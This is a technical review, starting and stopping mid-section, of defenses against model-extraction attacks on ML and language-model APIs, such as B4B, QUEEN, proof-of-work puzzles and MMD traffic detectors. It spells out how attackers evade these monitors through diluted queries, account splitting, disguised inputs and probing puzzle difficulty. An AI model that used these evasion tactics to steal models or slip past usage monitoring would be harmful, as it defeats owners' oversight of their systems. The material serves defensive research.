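| House numbers | 50.7% → 14.6% | 71.1% → 41.4% | 82.5% → 15.7% |

Blocking ruined surrogates trained on noise or unrelated photographs. It did much less against attackers who altered genuine pictures, probably because they started with a few good examples and received correct answers before the block.

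In these results, higher alarm levels did not correspond to more effective attacks. On traffic signs and house numbers, unrelated photographs raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0, while random noise still raised one at 1.5, even though the photographs produced far better surrogates. The score reflects how unnatural the queries are, so an owner who blocked accounts only at the highest level would mostly stop the weakest attackers.

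It is hard to tell how honest customers would fare. Pal and colleagues simulated customers who sent ordinary test pictures and customers who sent related pictures from classes the victim model had never learned, such as new kinds of traffic sign. Neither group set off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.25 the unfamiliar classes set off alarms for clothing and traffic signs. The main text gives the threshold in the blocking experiment as 0.25, while the appendix gives it as 0.5. The paper does not report a false positive rate over many accounts.

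### Comparing an account class by class

An honest customer's queries may differ from the training data only because they cover fewer classes. A veterinary clinic that sends only pictures of cats and dogs to a classifier of ten kinds of object has an unusual mix of queries, although each picture is ordinary. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles this by comparing each class separately.

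Their detector takes the features that the victim computes for each picture and keeps a window of them for each account, usually the latest 64. It groups these by predicted class and calculates

score = sum over classes of (n_c / N) × d_c

d_c = ‖m_c − μ_c‖² + tr(S_c + R_c − 2(S_c R_c)^½)

Here n_c of the N features in the window belong to class c. They have mean m_c and covariance S_c, which describes their spread. The training pictures of that class have mean μ_c and covariance R_c. A class the customer never asks about adds nothing to the score.

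Above the threshold, the account receives random labels. Mei and colleagues chose the threshold so that the defense would barely reduce accuracy on the victim's test pictures. On CIFAR-10, KnockoffNets produced a surrogate with 87.1% accuracy without the defense and 10.3% with it, about the same as guessing. The defense worked equally well when the victim returned only its top class, the setting in which many of the single-input defenses were weak. Honest users lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy on any dataset.

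A harder test used honest customers whose pictures came from a different collection and covered only three of the CIFAR-10 classes. With the threshold set to pass 95% of honest queries, the detector let through 1.8% of attack queries, compared with 58% for a detector based on the victim's confidence. That is a large improvement, but wrongly flagging 5% of honest queries would still be a problem. If 1% of queries were extraction, only about one flag in six would be correct, and the honest customers behind the other flags would get random labels.

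Mei and colleagues estimate that the detector needs 64 kilobytes of storage per account, and the defense added less than 5 milliseconds to each query. Returning random labels also takes almost no computation, so the defense waits for suspicion mainly to avoid giving honest customers wrong answers.

### B4B and the number of buckets filled

VarDetect and Mei's detector both flag queries that differ from the training data, so an attacker with enough suitable pictures can evade them. In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) instead look at how varied the queries are. B4B protects an encoder, a model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which customers use to train their own small classifiers. One of the two encoders tested returned 2,048 numbers for every picture, which gives an attacker far more to learn from than a handful of class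 probabilities.

B4B divides the space of possible embeddings into 4,096 buckets, using a hash function that tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket. It records which buckets each account has filled, using one bit per bucket, or 512 bytes per account. In the experiments, customers with a single task, such as recognizing clothing or house numbers, filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. Varied photographs from ImageNet filled about 80% after roughly 100,000 queries.

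The account then receives embeddings with random noise added. If c is the fraction of buckets filled, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × c/β) − 1)

The owner picks a coverage β that counts as too much and the noise α to apply there, while a small λ keeps the curve almost flat at the start. Dubiński and colleagues used λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 0.8, which simplifies the formula to

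σ = 0.000001 × (10^(7.5c) − 1)

Every further 10 percentage points of coverage multiplies the noise by about 5.6. At 30% coverage, σ is still only about 0.0002.

Honest users who trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the embeddings reached 90.2% accuracy with B4B and 90.4% without it. On the same task, B4B cut the accuracy of a surrogate encoder trained on 50,000 answers from 65.2% to 35.7%, and of one trained on 100,000 answers from 68.1% to 12.0%. With B4B, collecting more answers therefore gave the attacker a worse copy, though an attacker who noticed this could discard the later answers. Protection was weaker on the clothing task, where the surrogate kept about 70% accuracy.

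Dubiński and colleagues also tried adding the same noise to every user's embeddings. When the noise was strong enough to hold the 50,000-query surrogate to 36.3% accuracy, honest users' accuracy fell to 65.1%. B4B gave about the same protection and left honest users almost unaffected. This is good evidence for escalation when customers have narrow tasks.

This evidence is much weaker for customers with broad tasks. A company that uses embeddings to organize a general photo library would fill buckets much as a thief does. When Dubiński and colleagues lowered β to 30%, accuracy for honest CIFAR-10 users fell by more than two points, and they warn that more complicated tasks could lose accuracy at 50%.

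Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *ADAGE*, apply the same idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked data such as social networks. ADAGE matches each query to the nearest community, or group of densely linked points, in the training data. It counts the communities each user has covered and alters answers more as the count grows. It addresses a difficult case in which the attacker's data comes from the same distribution as the victim's, so there may be nothing unfamiliar to detect. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* objects that ADAGE must keep query records and leaves an attacker's early queries unprotected. The same objection applies to B4B.

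### QUEEN and the sensitivity of each class

*QUEEN* adds up what an account has learned about each class of an image classifier. Before offering the model to customers, the owner maps the features of the training pictures onto a plane, where each class forms a cluster. The owner records each cluster's center and the average distance D of its pictures from that center. A circle of radius D around the center marks the sensitive region, because pictures near the center turned out to be the most useful for training another model.

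If a query lands at distance x from the center, its sensitivity is

s = ½ erfc((x − D) / D)

where erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the center and 0.5 at the edge of the circle. QUEEN treats each query inside the region as a small disc of radius r and adds it to a running total for that class:

total = (r² / D²) × sum of s²

It skips a query that lands within r of one it has already recorded. Escalation starts when the total for a class exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in the main experiments. In a hypothetical case where D is ten times r and every query lands halfway between the center and the edge, each recorded query adds about 0.0058, so the account crosses the threshold on the 35th.

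From then on, new queries in that region receive probabilities meant to push the surrogate's training backward. QUEEN estimates what the surrogate would currently answer by averaging several models that the owner has trained on parts of the data. It then returns something close to

2 × surrogate's estimated answer − victim's answer

Suppose the surrogate would give dog, cat and truck probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the victim gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. QUEEN sends the attacker 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 instead. The real answer would have pulled the surrogate's probability for dog up from 0.5 toward 0.7, and the false one pulls it down by the same amount, toward 0.3. If the formula gives a negative number, QUEEN finds the valid set of probabilities that points most nearly in the same direction.

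QUEEN is partly an always-on defense. Even before an account reaches the threshold, it distorts the probabilities returned for any query outside the sensitive region, though the top class stays the same. Since the region's radius is an average distance, a fair share of even the owner's training pictures must lie outside it.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who trained directly on 50,000 answers got a surrogate with 10.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% when there was no defense. But an attacker who kept only the top class of each answer reached 81.2%, and one who used pBayes to estimate the original probabilities from the altered ones reached 84.2%. Accuracy for honest users fell from 92.7% to 90.0%, which is too large a loss for a defense that lowers a competent attacker's accuracy by only about three points.

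QUEEN and B4B also treat specialized customers differently. A customer who sends only pictures of dogs fills few of B4B's buckets, but may cross QUEEN's threshold for dogs as quickly as a thief would.

### A hard threshold or a gradual rise

Suppose an attacker opens one account with a B4B-protected encoder and sends varied photographs. The table compares B4B's formula with a hard rule that adds no noise until the account has filled 60% of the buckets and then adds the full amount. The coverage figures are invented, except for the one in the last row, which matches what Dubiński and colleagues observed.

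| Queries sent | Buckets filled | Gradual rise: noise σ | Hard rule: noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4,096 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 30% | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 0.006 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 60% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 65,000 | 70% | 0.18 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 1 | 1 |

Under the hard rule, the attacker collects almost 40,000 clean answers before the quality collapses. They could find where the noise began by resending an old picture and comparing the two embeddings, then stop there and open another account. The gradual rise has no such obvious point. The attacker can still estimate the noise by repeating pictures, but has to decide how much of it to tolerate.

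The gradual rise also harms an honest customer less if they slightly exceed the threshold. At 62% coverage, B4B would add noise of about 0.04, while the hard rule would add 1. An owner who cannot measure coverage precisely, or doesn't know how varied honest customers' work can be, has good reason to prefer the gradual rise.

But B4B's curve is so steep that it behaves much like a threshold. The noise grows almost 180-fold between 50% and 80% coverage, and everything before that is close to free for the attacker. Dubiński and colleagues say that accuracy on their test tasks falls to guessing at a σ of about 0.5, which the account would reach at 76% coverage. (That figure is hard to square with their test of constant noise, in which honest users kept 65% accuracy at a σ of 10.)

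A defense that escalates gradually needs a response that can vary in strength, such as noise. Dubiński and colleagues mention higher prices, longer waits and proof-of-work puzzles as alternatives. Closing an account is all-or-nothing, so it requires a hard threshold, preferably with a person checking the case first, as in VarDetect's original design.

How much history a detector keeps also matters. VarDetect keeps only the last 100 queries, so an attacker can clear a bad record by sending 100 innocent ones. This doesn't work against B4B, because its buckets stay filled, but that also means an honest account's coverage can only rise over the years.

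### Hiding among innocent queries

Pal and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the window and diluted their queries with ordinary ones. At a dilution of 15%, an attacker sends 15 attack queries and then 85 ordinary ones. With a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect detected every attack at 15% except one on traffic signs, which it detected at 25%. On the clothing classifier, it missed the attackers who diluted to 5%.

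From this, Pal and colleagues conclude that evasion multiplies the number of queries by 4 to 6.67. These figures are 1/0.25 and 1/0.15, but VarDetect still caught the attacker at those dilutions, so successful evasion takes somewhat more queries. On the clothing classifier, the true multiplier is between 6.67 and 20, because they tested no dilutions between 15% and 5%.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test with steps of 10 percentage points. Its detector, FDINet, measures how far a picture's features lie from those of typical training pictures of the same class, at five depths in the victim's network. A small classifier labels each query from these distances, and FDINet raises an alarm if too many in a batch look suspicious. With batches of only 50 queries, it caught 80% to 100% of batches from six attacks on four datasets. To evade it, attackers had to send 2.5 to 5.8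 times as many queries in total.

Whether this deters anyone depends on the price. At a hypothetical $1.50 per thousand queries, a 50,000-query attack costs $75, and evading FDINet would raise that to between about $190 and $440. The attacker still saves most of the cost of building a model. The innocent queries may also help the attacker, since each new genuine picture gets a correct answer that the attacker can train on.

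The supply of genuine pictures may limit an attacker more than the cost of queries does. Mei and colleagues gave attackers 500 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures to spread among their other queries. The surrogate reached 87.1% accuracy without the defense and 10.6% with it. Training on the 500 genuine pictures alone would have reached 35.8%, so under the defense the other queries made the surrogate less accurate. With 5,000 genuine pictures, accuracy was 89.3% without the defense, 25.9% with it, and 70.8% from the genuine pictures alone.

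However, these attackers never had many genuine pictures. For CIFAR-10, Mei and colleagues kept the number of genuine pictures below 10% of the number of other queries, because they assumed that someone with plenty of suitable data would not need to steal a model. Atli and colleagues point out that suitable pictures are easy to collect, which counts against this assumption. In Pal and colleagues' test, the attackers who escaped detection had made 95% of their queries innocent. An attacker with few genuine pictures might also repeat them or alter them slightly. Mei and colleagues suggest watching for unusually many near-identical features, but did not test this.

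Attackers can also disguise their pictures. Pal and colleagues gave an attacker full access to VarDetect's encoder and let the attacker adjust each picture, in up to 5,000 small steps, to make it look ordinary. VarDetect still caught the attacker every time, although this test used only a classifier of handwritten digits. In a similar test, FDINet's detection rate for KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to as low as 32% when attackers adjusted their pictures to imitate the features of genuine ones.

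### Splitting the work among accounts

The obvious way to evade all of these history-based defenses is to split the queries across accounts. Ten accounts that each explore a tenth of an encoder's range would look like ten customers with narrow tasks. Mei and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and *QUEEN* leaves it to systems that check internet addresses. To protect new customers from false alarms, Mei's detector fills each empty window with random training pictures, which also supplies the innocent queries that a new attacker would otherwise have to find.

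To make the answers from different accounts hard to combine, B4B gives each account its own transformation of the embeddings. It can shuffle the numbers, insert constants or apply an affine transformation, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant vector. An honest customer's embeddings all go through the same transformation, so a classifier trained on them works about as well as one trained on the originals. A thief with two accounts gets two sets of embeddings that don't match, and must send some pictures through both accounts to learn how to convert one set into the other. ADAGE borrows this technique.

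Dubiński and colleagues tested it with affine transformations and about 100,000 queries in total.

| Accounts used | Surrogate accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1, no defense | 68.1% |
| 1 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 39.6% |
| 3 | 33.9% |
| 4 | 34.0% |
| 5 | 32.7% |
| 6 | 26.6% |

Splitting the work between two accounts more than tripled the surrogate's accuracy, but adding more accounts didn't help further. Dubiński and colleagues say that ten accounts would leave no usable data, because the shared pictures would use up all the queries. But this limit comes from the size of the test. In the two-account attack, each account used 10,000 queries on shared pictures, so ten accounts with 10,000 queries each would have none left. An attacker with more queries would not face that limit.

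A better conversion method might also help the attacker. Without noise, 2,049 suitable shared pictures exactly determine an affine transformation of 2,048 numbers. The owner can instead turn the embeddings into binary strings, which is harder to undo, but this cut honest users' accuracy on house numbers from 75.5% to 68.4%.

The technique also depends on the type of output the model returns. A customer can work with shuffled embeddings because only their own classifier uses them. A class label or a written answer has to mean the same thing to everyone, so a chatbot's owner cannot scramble its replies differently for each account.

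FDINet instead looks for accounts that work together. Yao and colleagues noticed that queries from the same attack have similar feature distances, so FDINet uses a statistical test to compare two accounts' average distances and treats the accounts as colluding if the difference is not significant. In a simulation with 100 accounts, of which 2 to 20 were colluding, it classified pairs of accounts with more than 91% accuracy for every attack.

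The test can mistake accounts that share a source of pictures for accounts that share an owner. It had trouble separating two attacks, KnockoffNets and ActiveThief, because both used the same dataset. Two honest companies that buy pictures from the same supplier might look just as closely connected.

The simulation also favored the detector. Each account sent 50,000 queries, as many as a complete attack in most of these experiments. Real attackers split their queries to keep each account's share small, and the account networks seen in practice have run to thousands of accounts. To save time, FDINet compares only accounts that its ordinary detector has already marked as suspicious. It can therefore connect attackers it has already caught, but would miss a network in which every account looks honest on its own.

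## Calibrated proof of work: making suspicious users compute more

Defenses that alter answers harm honest customers whenever the detector wrongly flags them. Dziedzic and colleagues leave every answer intact but make the customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving it. The puzzles stay easy for customers whose queries look normal and become much harder for those who seem to be copying the model. A wrongly flagged customer still gets unaltered answers but waits longer for them.

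When a customer sends a batch of pictures to a classifier, the server first estimates how much the answers would reveal about the training data. It adds this estimate, called the privacy cost, to a running total for the account. It then compares the total with what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries, and sets a puzzle whose difficulty depends on the gap. The customer's computer solves the puzzle and sends back the solution. After the server checks it, the victim model classifies the pictures and returns its ordinary answers. The running total is a single number, so the server stores even less per account than B4B does.

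### Disagreement as a sign of leakage

The privacy cost comes from PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method for training models on sensitive data. *Privacy and machine learning* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2018) explains it with medical records. The owner divides the training data into non-overlapping parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. A patient named Jane Smith appears in only one part, so only one teacher learns from her record. If nearly all the teachers classify a new patient as healthy, the result would have been the same without Jane's record and reveals nothing about it. If the teachers are evenly split, the one trained on her record could decide the result, and the answer might reveal something about her.

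PATE counts the teachers' votes, adds random noise to each count and returns the class with the highest total. The chance that the noise changes the winner is roughly

½ × sum over other classes of erfc((n* − n_i) / 2σ)

where n* is the number of votes for the leading class, n_i the number for another class, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For handwritten digits, Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers and a σ of 10. If 240 teachers vote for 7 and 10 vote for 1, the chance is practically zero. If 110 vote for 7, 100 vote for 1 and the other votes are scattered, it is about 24%, and the picture has a much higher privacy cost.

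*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the mathematics in which the privacy losses from successive answers add up, so a running total can be kept. Its system declines to answer when the teachers disagree too much. Dziedzic and colleagues answer anyway, but require the customer to solve puzzles. They use the teachers only for scoring, and the customer's answer comes from the original model without any noise.

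This score can expose an attacker because teachers trained on different pictures of digits will usually give another digit the same label, but tend to give a photograph of a bus different labels. The privacy cost therefore resembles the out-of-distribution scores in other defenses, added up over an account's history. It measures what an answer reveals about individual training pictures, not how much a surrogate learns from it. For a digit classifier, 10,000 unrelated photographs had about twice the privacy cost of 10,000 genuine digits (5,301 and 2,576), but surrogates trained on the two sets were almost equally accurate (98.7% and 98.4%).

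### The puzzle

The puzzle is HashCash, a 1997 proposal for making junk email expensive to send, which Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes in detail. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The server sends a challenge text S, and the customer's computer looks for a suffix X such that

hash(S followed by X) begins with k zero bits

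The fastest method is to try one suffix after another. Each has a 1 in 2^k chance of working, so the search takes 2^k trials on average. The server needs only one hash to check the result. Because the server chooses the challenge, users can't compute solutions in advance.

Each extra zero bit doubles the average work, so four extra bits multiply it by 16. Take an invented computer that tries a million suffixes per second. At k = 20, a puzzle needs about 1.05 million trials and takes about a second. At k = 24, it needs 16.8 million and takes 17 seconds. Over 10,000 queries, the total rises from about 3 hours to 47, and the server's checking work doesn't change at all. (Luck matters for a single puzzle. About one in twenty takes more than three times the average.)

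The original HashCash software counted zeros in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so the smallest possible increase in difficulty was a factor of 16. Dziedzic and colleagues changed it to count single bits, which let them double the difficulty at each step.

They set the difficulty from the gap between the account's total and the expected one:

x = |account's total privacy cost − expected total for an honest customer|

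puzzle time = a^x

With their setting of a = 1.0075, each increase of 93 in x doubles the time, which is equivalent to requiring one more zero bit. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a total below the expected one also makes the puzzle harder, so an honest customer with unusually clear pictures would have to do slightly more computation.

The rise is extremely steep. In the digits attack with unrelated photographs, x ended at about 2,700, and the formula alone would have made the last puzzles take about 700 million times as long as the first. The measured slowdowns were far smaller, so the difficulty was presumably capped or rescaled in the experiments.

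### Who was slowed down

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defense on four datasets (digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10) against eight attacks. To represent honest customers, they sent random pictures from the same source as the victim's training data. They report that attackers' privacy cost grew up to 7 times faster than an honest customer's, and that the defense multiplied querying time by up to 100 for attackers and by less than 2 for honest customers. Their detailed timings give the following slowdowns, some well above 100-fold.

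| Who is asking | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Surrogate accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 1.1× | 1.03× | 1.2× | – |
| MixMatch, genuine pictures | 1.1× | 1.03× | 1.2× | 91.7% |
| JBDA, altered genuine pictures | 1.2× | 7.7× | 1.3× | 30.5% |
| KnockoffNets, pictures from another dataset | 289× | 40× | 174× | 87.8% |
| CopyCat, pictures from another dataset | 289× | 40× | 174× | 78.1% |
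| DataFree, synthetic pictures | 19× | 4.8× | 9× | 87.2% |

The puzzles had almost no effect on MixMatch, which produced the best surrogate. An attacker using MixMatch has genuine pictures of the right kind but no labels. The victim labels some of them, and MixMatch also learns from the rest, partly by guessing their labels from several altered versions of each picture. On CIFAR-10 it needed only 8,000 queries, and on digits 100 queries were enough for 98% accuracy. The teachers agree about genuine pictures, so this attacker's privacy cost looks like an honest customer's. Dziedzic and colleagues answer that an attacker may not be able to collect such pictures, but Atli and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic.

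The puzzles also slowed JBDA only a little on two of the three datasets, though its CIFAR-10 surrogate was too poor to worry an owner much. DataFree had a smaller slowdown than KnockoffNets mainly because it was already so slow. Its 20 million queries to the CIFAR-10 model took about four days without puzzles and 34 days with them.

Small differences in privacy cost produced these slowdowns, which is more worrying for honest customers. With 9,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 model, the KnockoffNets attacker's total privacy cost was only 18% higher than the honest customer's, yet querying took 161 times as long. An honest company whose pictures are slightly harder than average, because its cameras are old or its products unusual, could easily have a total 18% above the expected one. It would still receive correct answers, but waiting 161 times as long would in effect deny it the service. Dziedzic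 and colleagues suggest replacing the single expected total with an upper and a lower bound if honest customers vary a lot, though wider bounds would also give attackers more room to avoid the slowdown.

### Moving the computation to the requester

This defense gives every customer a puzzle and varies only the difficulty, without a yes-or-no flag. Like B4B's noise, it is much gentler than a ban for a customer just above the normal range.

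Calibrated proof of work increases total computation, whereas escalation usually saves it. In the formula d + f·s, the flagged share f is 1 because everyone solves puzzles, and customers do the computation s instead of the owner. This work is all extra, since nobody has any use for the hashes. Calibration can direct most of it to attackers, depending on what share of queries are extraction. In the CIFAR-10 tests, puzzles took an honest customer about 0.004 seconds per query and the KnockoffNets attacker about 2.9 seconds. At those rates, attackers would do 88% of the puzzle work if 1% of queries were extraction, but only 7% if 0.01% were.

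The owner has extra work too, because the teachers have to score every query. Dziedzic and colleagues measured the time to answer 64 queries with and without this step:

| | Answer only | Answer and privacy cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.21 s | 0.46 s | 2.2× |
| House numbers | 0.25 s | 2.17 s | 8.7× |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 s | 1.03 s | 4.1× |

By this measure, the detector alone takes one to eight times as long as producing the answer. The owner also has to train the 50 to 250 teachers.

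The scoring time also casts doubt on the reported slowdown of less than 2 times for honest customers, because the times before puzzles in the main results appear to include scoring. For example, 24,000 house-number queries took 833 seconds before puzzles. At the measured rates, they should take about 813 seconds with scoring and 94 without. Compared with a model that has no defense, honest customers appear to have waited about 2.5 times as long on digits, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 9 times on house numbers. The owner could shorten the wait by paying for more hardware.

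Simpler scores, such as the entropy of the victim's probabilities, took no measurable extra time. Dziedzic and colleagues preferred the privacy cost because it better separated attackers from customers and because an attacker can't calculate it without the training data.

### Attackers who can afford the puzzles

To fight spam, Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that the sender of an email should first perform a computation. Laurie and Clayton (2004) recount this proposal in *"Proof-of-Work" proves not to work* and ask how hard the puzzle would have to be, both to make spam unprofitable and to stop spammers who use other people's hacked computers. They found that a puzzle hard enough to reduce spam would also burden legitimate senders. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (Horsfall, 2018), Clayton added that puzzles stop only the least profitable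 spam because the bad guys have more computers than the good guys.

In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen responded to Laurie and Clayton by proposing to use existing filters to impose the computation selectively on spam. Calibrated proof of work applies the same idea to model extraction. This is a good answer to Laurie and Clayton's objection when the filter works, but the objection still applies in full to an attacker with genuine pictures, who gets the same easy puzzles as everyone else.

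An attacker may be able to afford even the hard puzzles. With puzzles, the KnockoffNets attack on CIFAR-10 took 24 hours instead of 8 minutes. At an assumed price of 5 cents per processor hour, that costs $1.20. The month of puzzles for the DataFree attack would cost about $37. An attacker can also divide the search for solutions among many rented machines to finish sooner.

In *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, Fukuda (2023) built a separate version for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured electricity use. For 5,000 queries, an honest customer's computer used 2.4 kilowatt-hours, while two attackers' used 9.4 and 11.5. At Fukuda's price of 31 yen per kilowatt-hour, the attackers paid about 290 and 360 yen, a couple of dollars each. The honest customer waited 9.6 seconds per query, far longer than in the original experiments, and the attackers waited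 about seven times as long. The size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on how the owner sets the difficulty.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reason in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that extraction is worthwhile only if it costs less than labeling the data by hand, which they estimate at up to $2,400 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who needs 20 million synthetic queries can then spend at most $0.00012 on each. At 5 cents per processor hour, the puzzles add about $0.000002 per query, far too little to change the decision. An ordinary API charge of $1.50 per thousand queries would come to $30,000 and rule out the attack.

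An attacker with 3,000 genuine pictures, by contrast, can afford 80 cents per query. A puzzle would have to run for 16 hours to cost that much.

### Attackers who adapt

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defense. They argue that these attackers face a conflict, because the queries with the lowest privacy cost tend to be the least useful for training a surrogate. Attackers with genuine pictures hardly need to adapt, since they already do the same amount of computation as honest customers, so the more interesting test used pictures from other datasets. One attacker, called WorstCase, knew the exact privacy cost of every picture and chose the pictures with the lowest. For this test the owner used a quicker version of the score, in which the most similar training pictures vote in place of the teachers.

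| | KnockoffNets: time | KnockoffNets: accuracy | WorstCase: time | WorstCase: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 42,513 s | 98.7% | 24,474 s | 95.3% |
| House numbers | 247,506 s | 92.5% | 254 s | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 290,377 s | 87.8% | 139,208 s | 70.5% |

The CIFAR-10 result supports the argument, since the attacker saved half the time but the surrogate's accuracy fell by 17 points. The defense failed on house numbers. The attacker finished in four minutes instead of almost three days, about as fast as an honest customer, and the surrogate lost only four points.

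Real attackers would not know the exact privacy cost. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that an attacker who can estimate it from the victim model's probabilities gets those probabilities too late to use them in choosing queries. However, in slides about the work, they list as an open problem that a puzzle reveals its difficulty before anyone solves it. An attacker could use a throwaway account to find out which pictures bring hard puzzles, abandon those puzzles, and send only the pictures that bring easy puzzles from another account.

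An attacker can get around the running total more simply by splitting queries across accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account. However, the puzzles on a new account start out easy. In the digits attack with unrelated photographs, an account's excess cost grew by about 0.27 per query, so the difficulty would double only after 340 queries. The attacker could split the 10,000 queries across thirty accounts without the difficulty doubling on any of them.

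Their second reply is that the owner could set the puzzle difficulty for each query separately and ignore the account's history. Splitting queries across accounts would then not reduce an attacker's work, because a picture would require the same computation whoever sent it. They left this for future work, and it would be hard to calibrate. The average attack query in their main results had between 1.1 and 2.7 times the privacy cost of an honest one, except in JBDA and MixMatch, where the difference was smaller. If difficulty rose steeply enough to penalize such a small difference, many honest queries would also get hard puzzles.

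### Waiting, storing or paying instead

Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles waste energy, but argue that honest customers do little extra work and that an attacker uses more energy to train the surrogate. They also suggest proof of elapsed time, in which the customer's processor is reserved but idle for a set period and special hardware certifies the wait.

Fukuda tested another substitute, proof of spacetime, which requires the customer to compute some data once and then store it for a set time. It reduced electricity use by 27% for the honest customer and 21% for attackers. The honest customer waited 6.1 seconds per query instead of 9.6, and attackers waited 72 seconds instead of 67. Fukuda recommends puzzles when suspicion is low and storage when it is high, which adds a second stage of escalation.

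*How to Keep a Model Stealing Adversary Busy?* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot, 2022) mentions that the owner could also charge more money for queries with a high privacy cost. A surcharge wastes no electricity and gives no advantage to customers with fast processors. However, honest customers with rare data would still pay it, and attackers with genuine pictures would still avoid it.

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps a flagged account open but adds random noise to the scores it receives. An attacker can remove the noise only by querying each picture many times and averaging the scores. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with enough noise to cut the victim model's accuracy to 75% of its normal level. The attacker's surrogate model reached 50.0% accuracy with one query per picture and 60.4% with 16, which is practically the same as without the defense. When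 the owner fixed the noise for each picture, repeating a query 16 times gained nothing, and the attacker would have had to send slightly different copies of each picture instead. However, the owner's servers have to answer all the repeated queries, and a wrongly flagged customer loses a quarter of the model's accuracy.

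## Detecting extraction in language-model traffic

Language models accept almost any question, so it is hard to identify a single text query as unfamiliar. Someone copying a model can ask for a proof, a summary or code in the same words a customer would use. Newer detectors therefore score a whole window of traffic by how much its mix of queries differs from the usual mix.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) describe a detector for language-model traffic in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure VarDetect uses for images, and the model's owner needs only traffic from honest users to set it up.

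### How the MMD detector works

The detector first passes each query through a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures the similarity of any two queries x and y as

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²)

which is 1 for identical queries and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The number h sets how quickly it falls, and Liu, Guo and Dong average the results for four values of h.

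To score a window, the detector compares its m queries, x₁ to x_m, with a batch of n past honest queries, y₁ to y_n:

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / mn] Σ k(x_i, y_j)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a query with itself. The score is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the honest batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. For an ordinary window, the three averages are about equal, so the score is near zero. In an invented example, the average similarity is 0.6 between two attack queries, 0.5 between two honest queries, and 0.45 between an attack query and an honest one. A window of only attack queries then scores 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.2.

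Honest queries in the window dilute this score quickly. If attack queries make up a share ρ of the window, the expected score is ρ² times the score of a pure attack window. In the example, it falls to 0.002 at a 10% share and 0.0005 at 5%. Random variation in the score is inversely proportional to the window size, so when the attacker halves their share, the owner needs roughly four times as many queries to detect the shift equally well.

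The detector repeats the comparison with 20 batches of honest queries and averages the scores. Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from comparing 1,000 pairs of honest batches. That should flag about 5% of honest windows, but the measured rate was 0.3%, because each threshold score came from a single comparison, while each window's score is an average of 20, which varies less. With one comparison per window, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

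### Two older detectors built for pictures

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) is designed to detect attackers who make synthetic pictures by altering earlier ones in fixed-size steps, as JBDA does. For each picture a client sends, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier one that the victim model put in the same class. An honest client's distances roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker's cluster around a few values. After 100 queries, PRADA starts calculating the distances' Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if it is too low.

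On a digit classifier, PRADA caught JBDA after 120 queries, only 20 of them synthetic, with no false alarms. Traffic signs were harder because a car that photographs the same sign several times as it approaches also produces uneven distances. A threshold that avoided flagging such clients missed one of four attacks. An attacker who knows about PRADA can restore the bell curve of distances with dummy queries, but Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 3 to 10 dummies for every useful query. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA assumes an attacker's queries come from clearly different sources and, in its own test, reports only a subtle gap between honest and malicious scores.

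SEAT, the other detector, looks for accounts that send many pairs of near-identical pictures.

In their original form, neither detector worked on text, because each flagged honest streams and attackers' streams at nearly the same rate. In tests by Liu, Guo and Dong, PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, while SEAT raised them on 14.3% of honest streams and 15.0% of attackers' streams.

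### Results on fourteen pairs of sources

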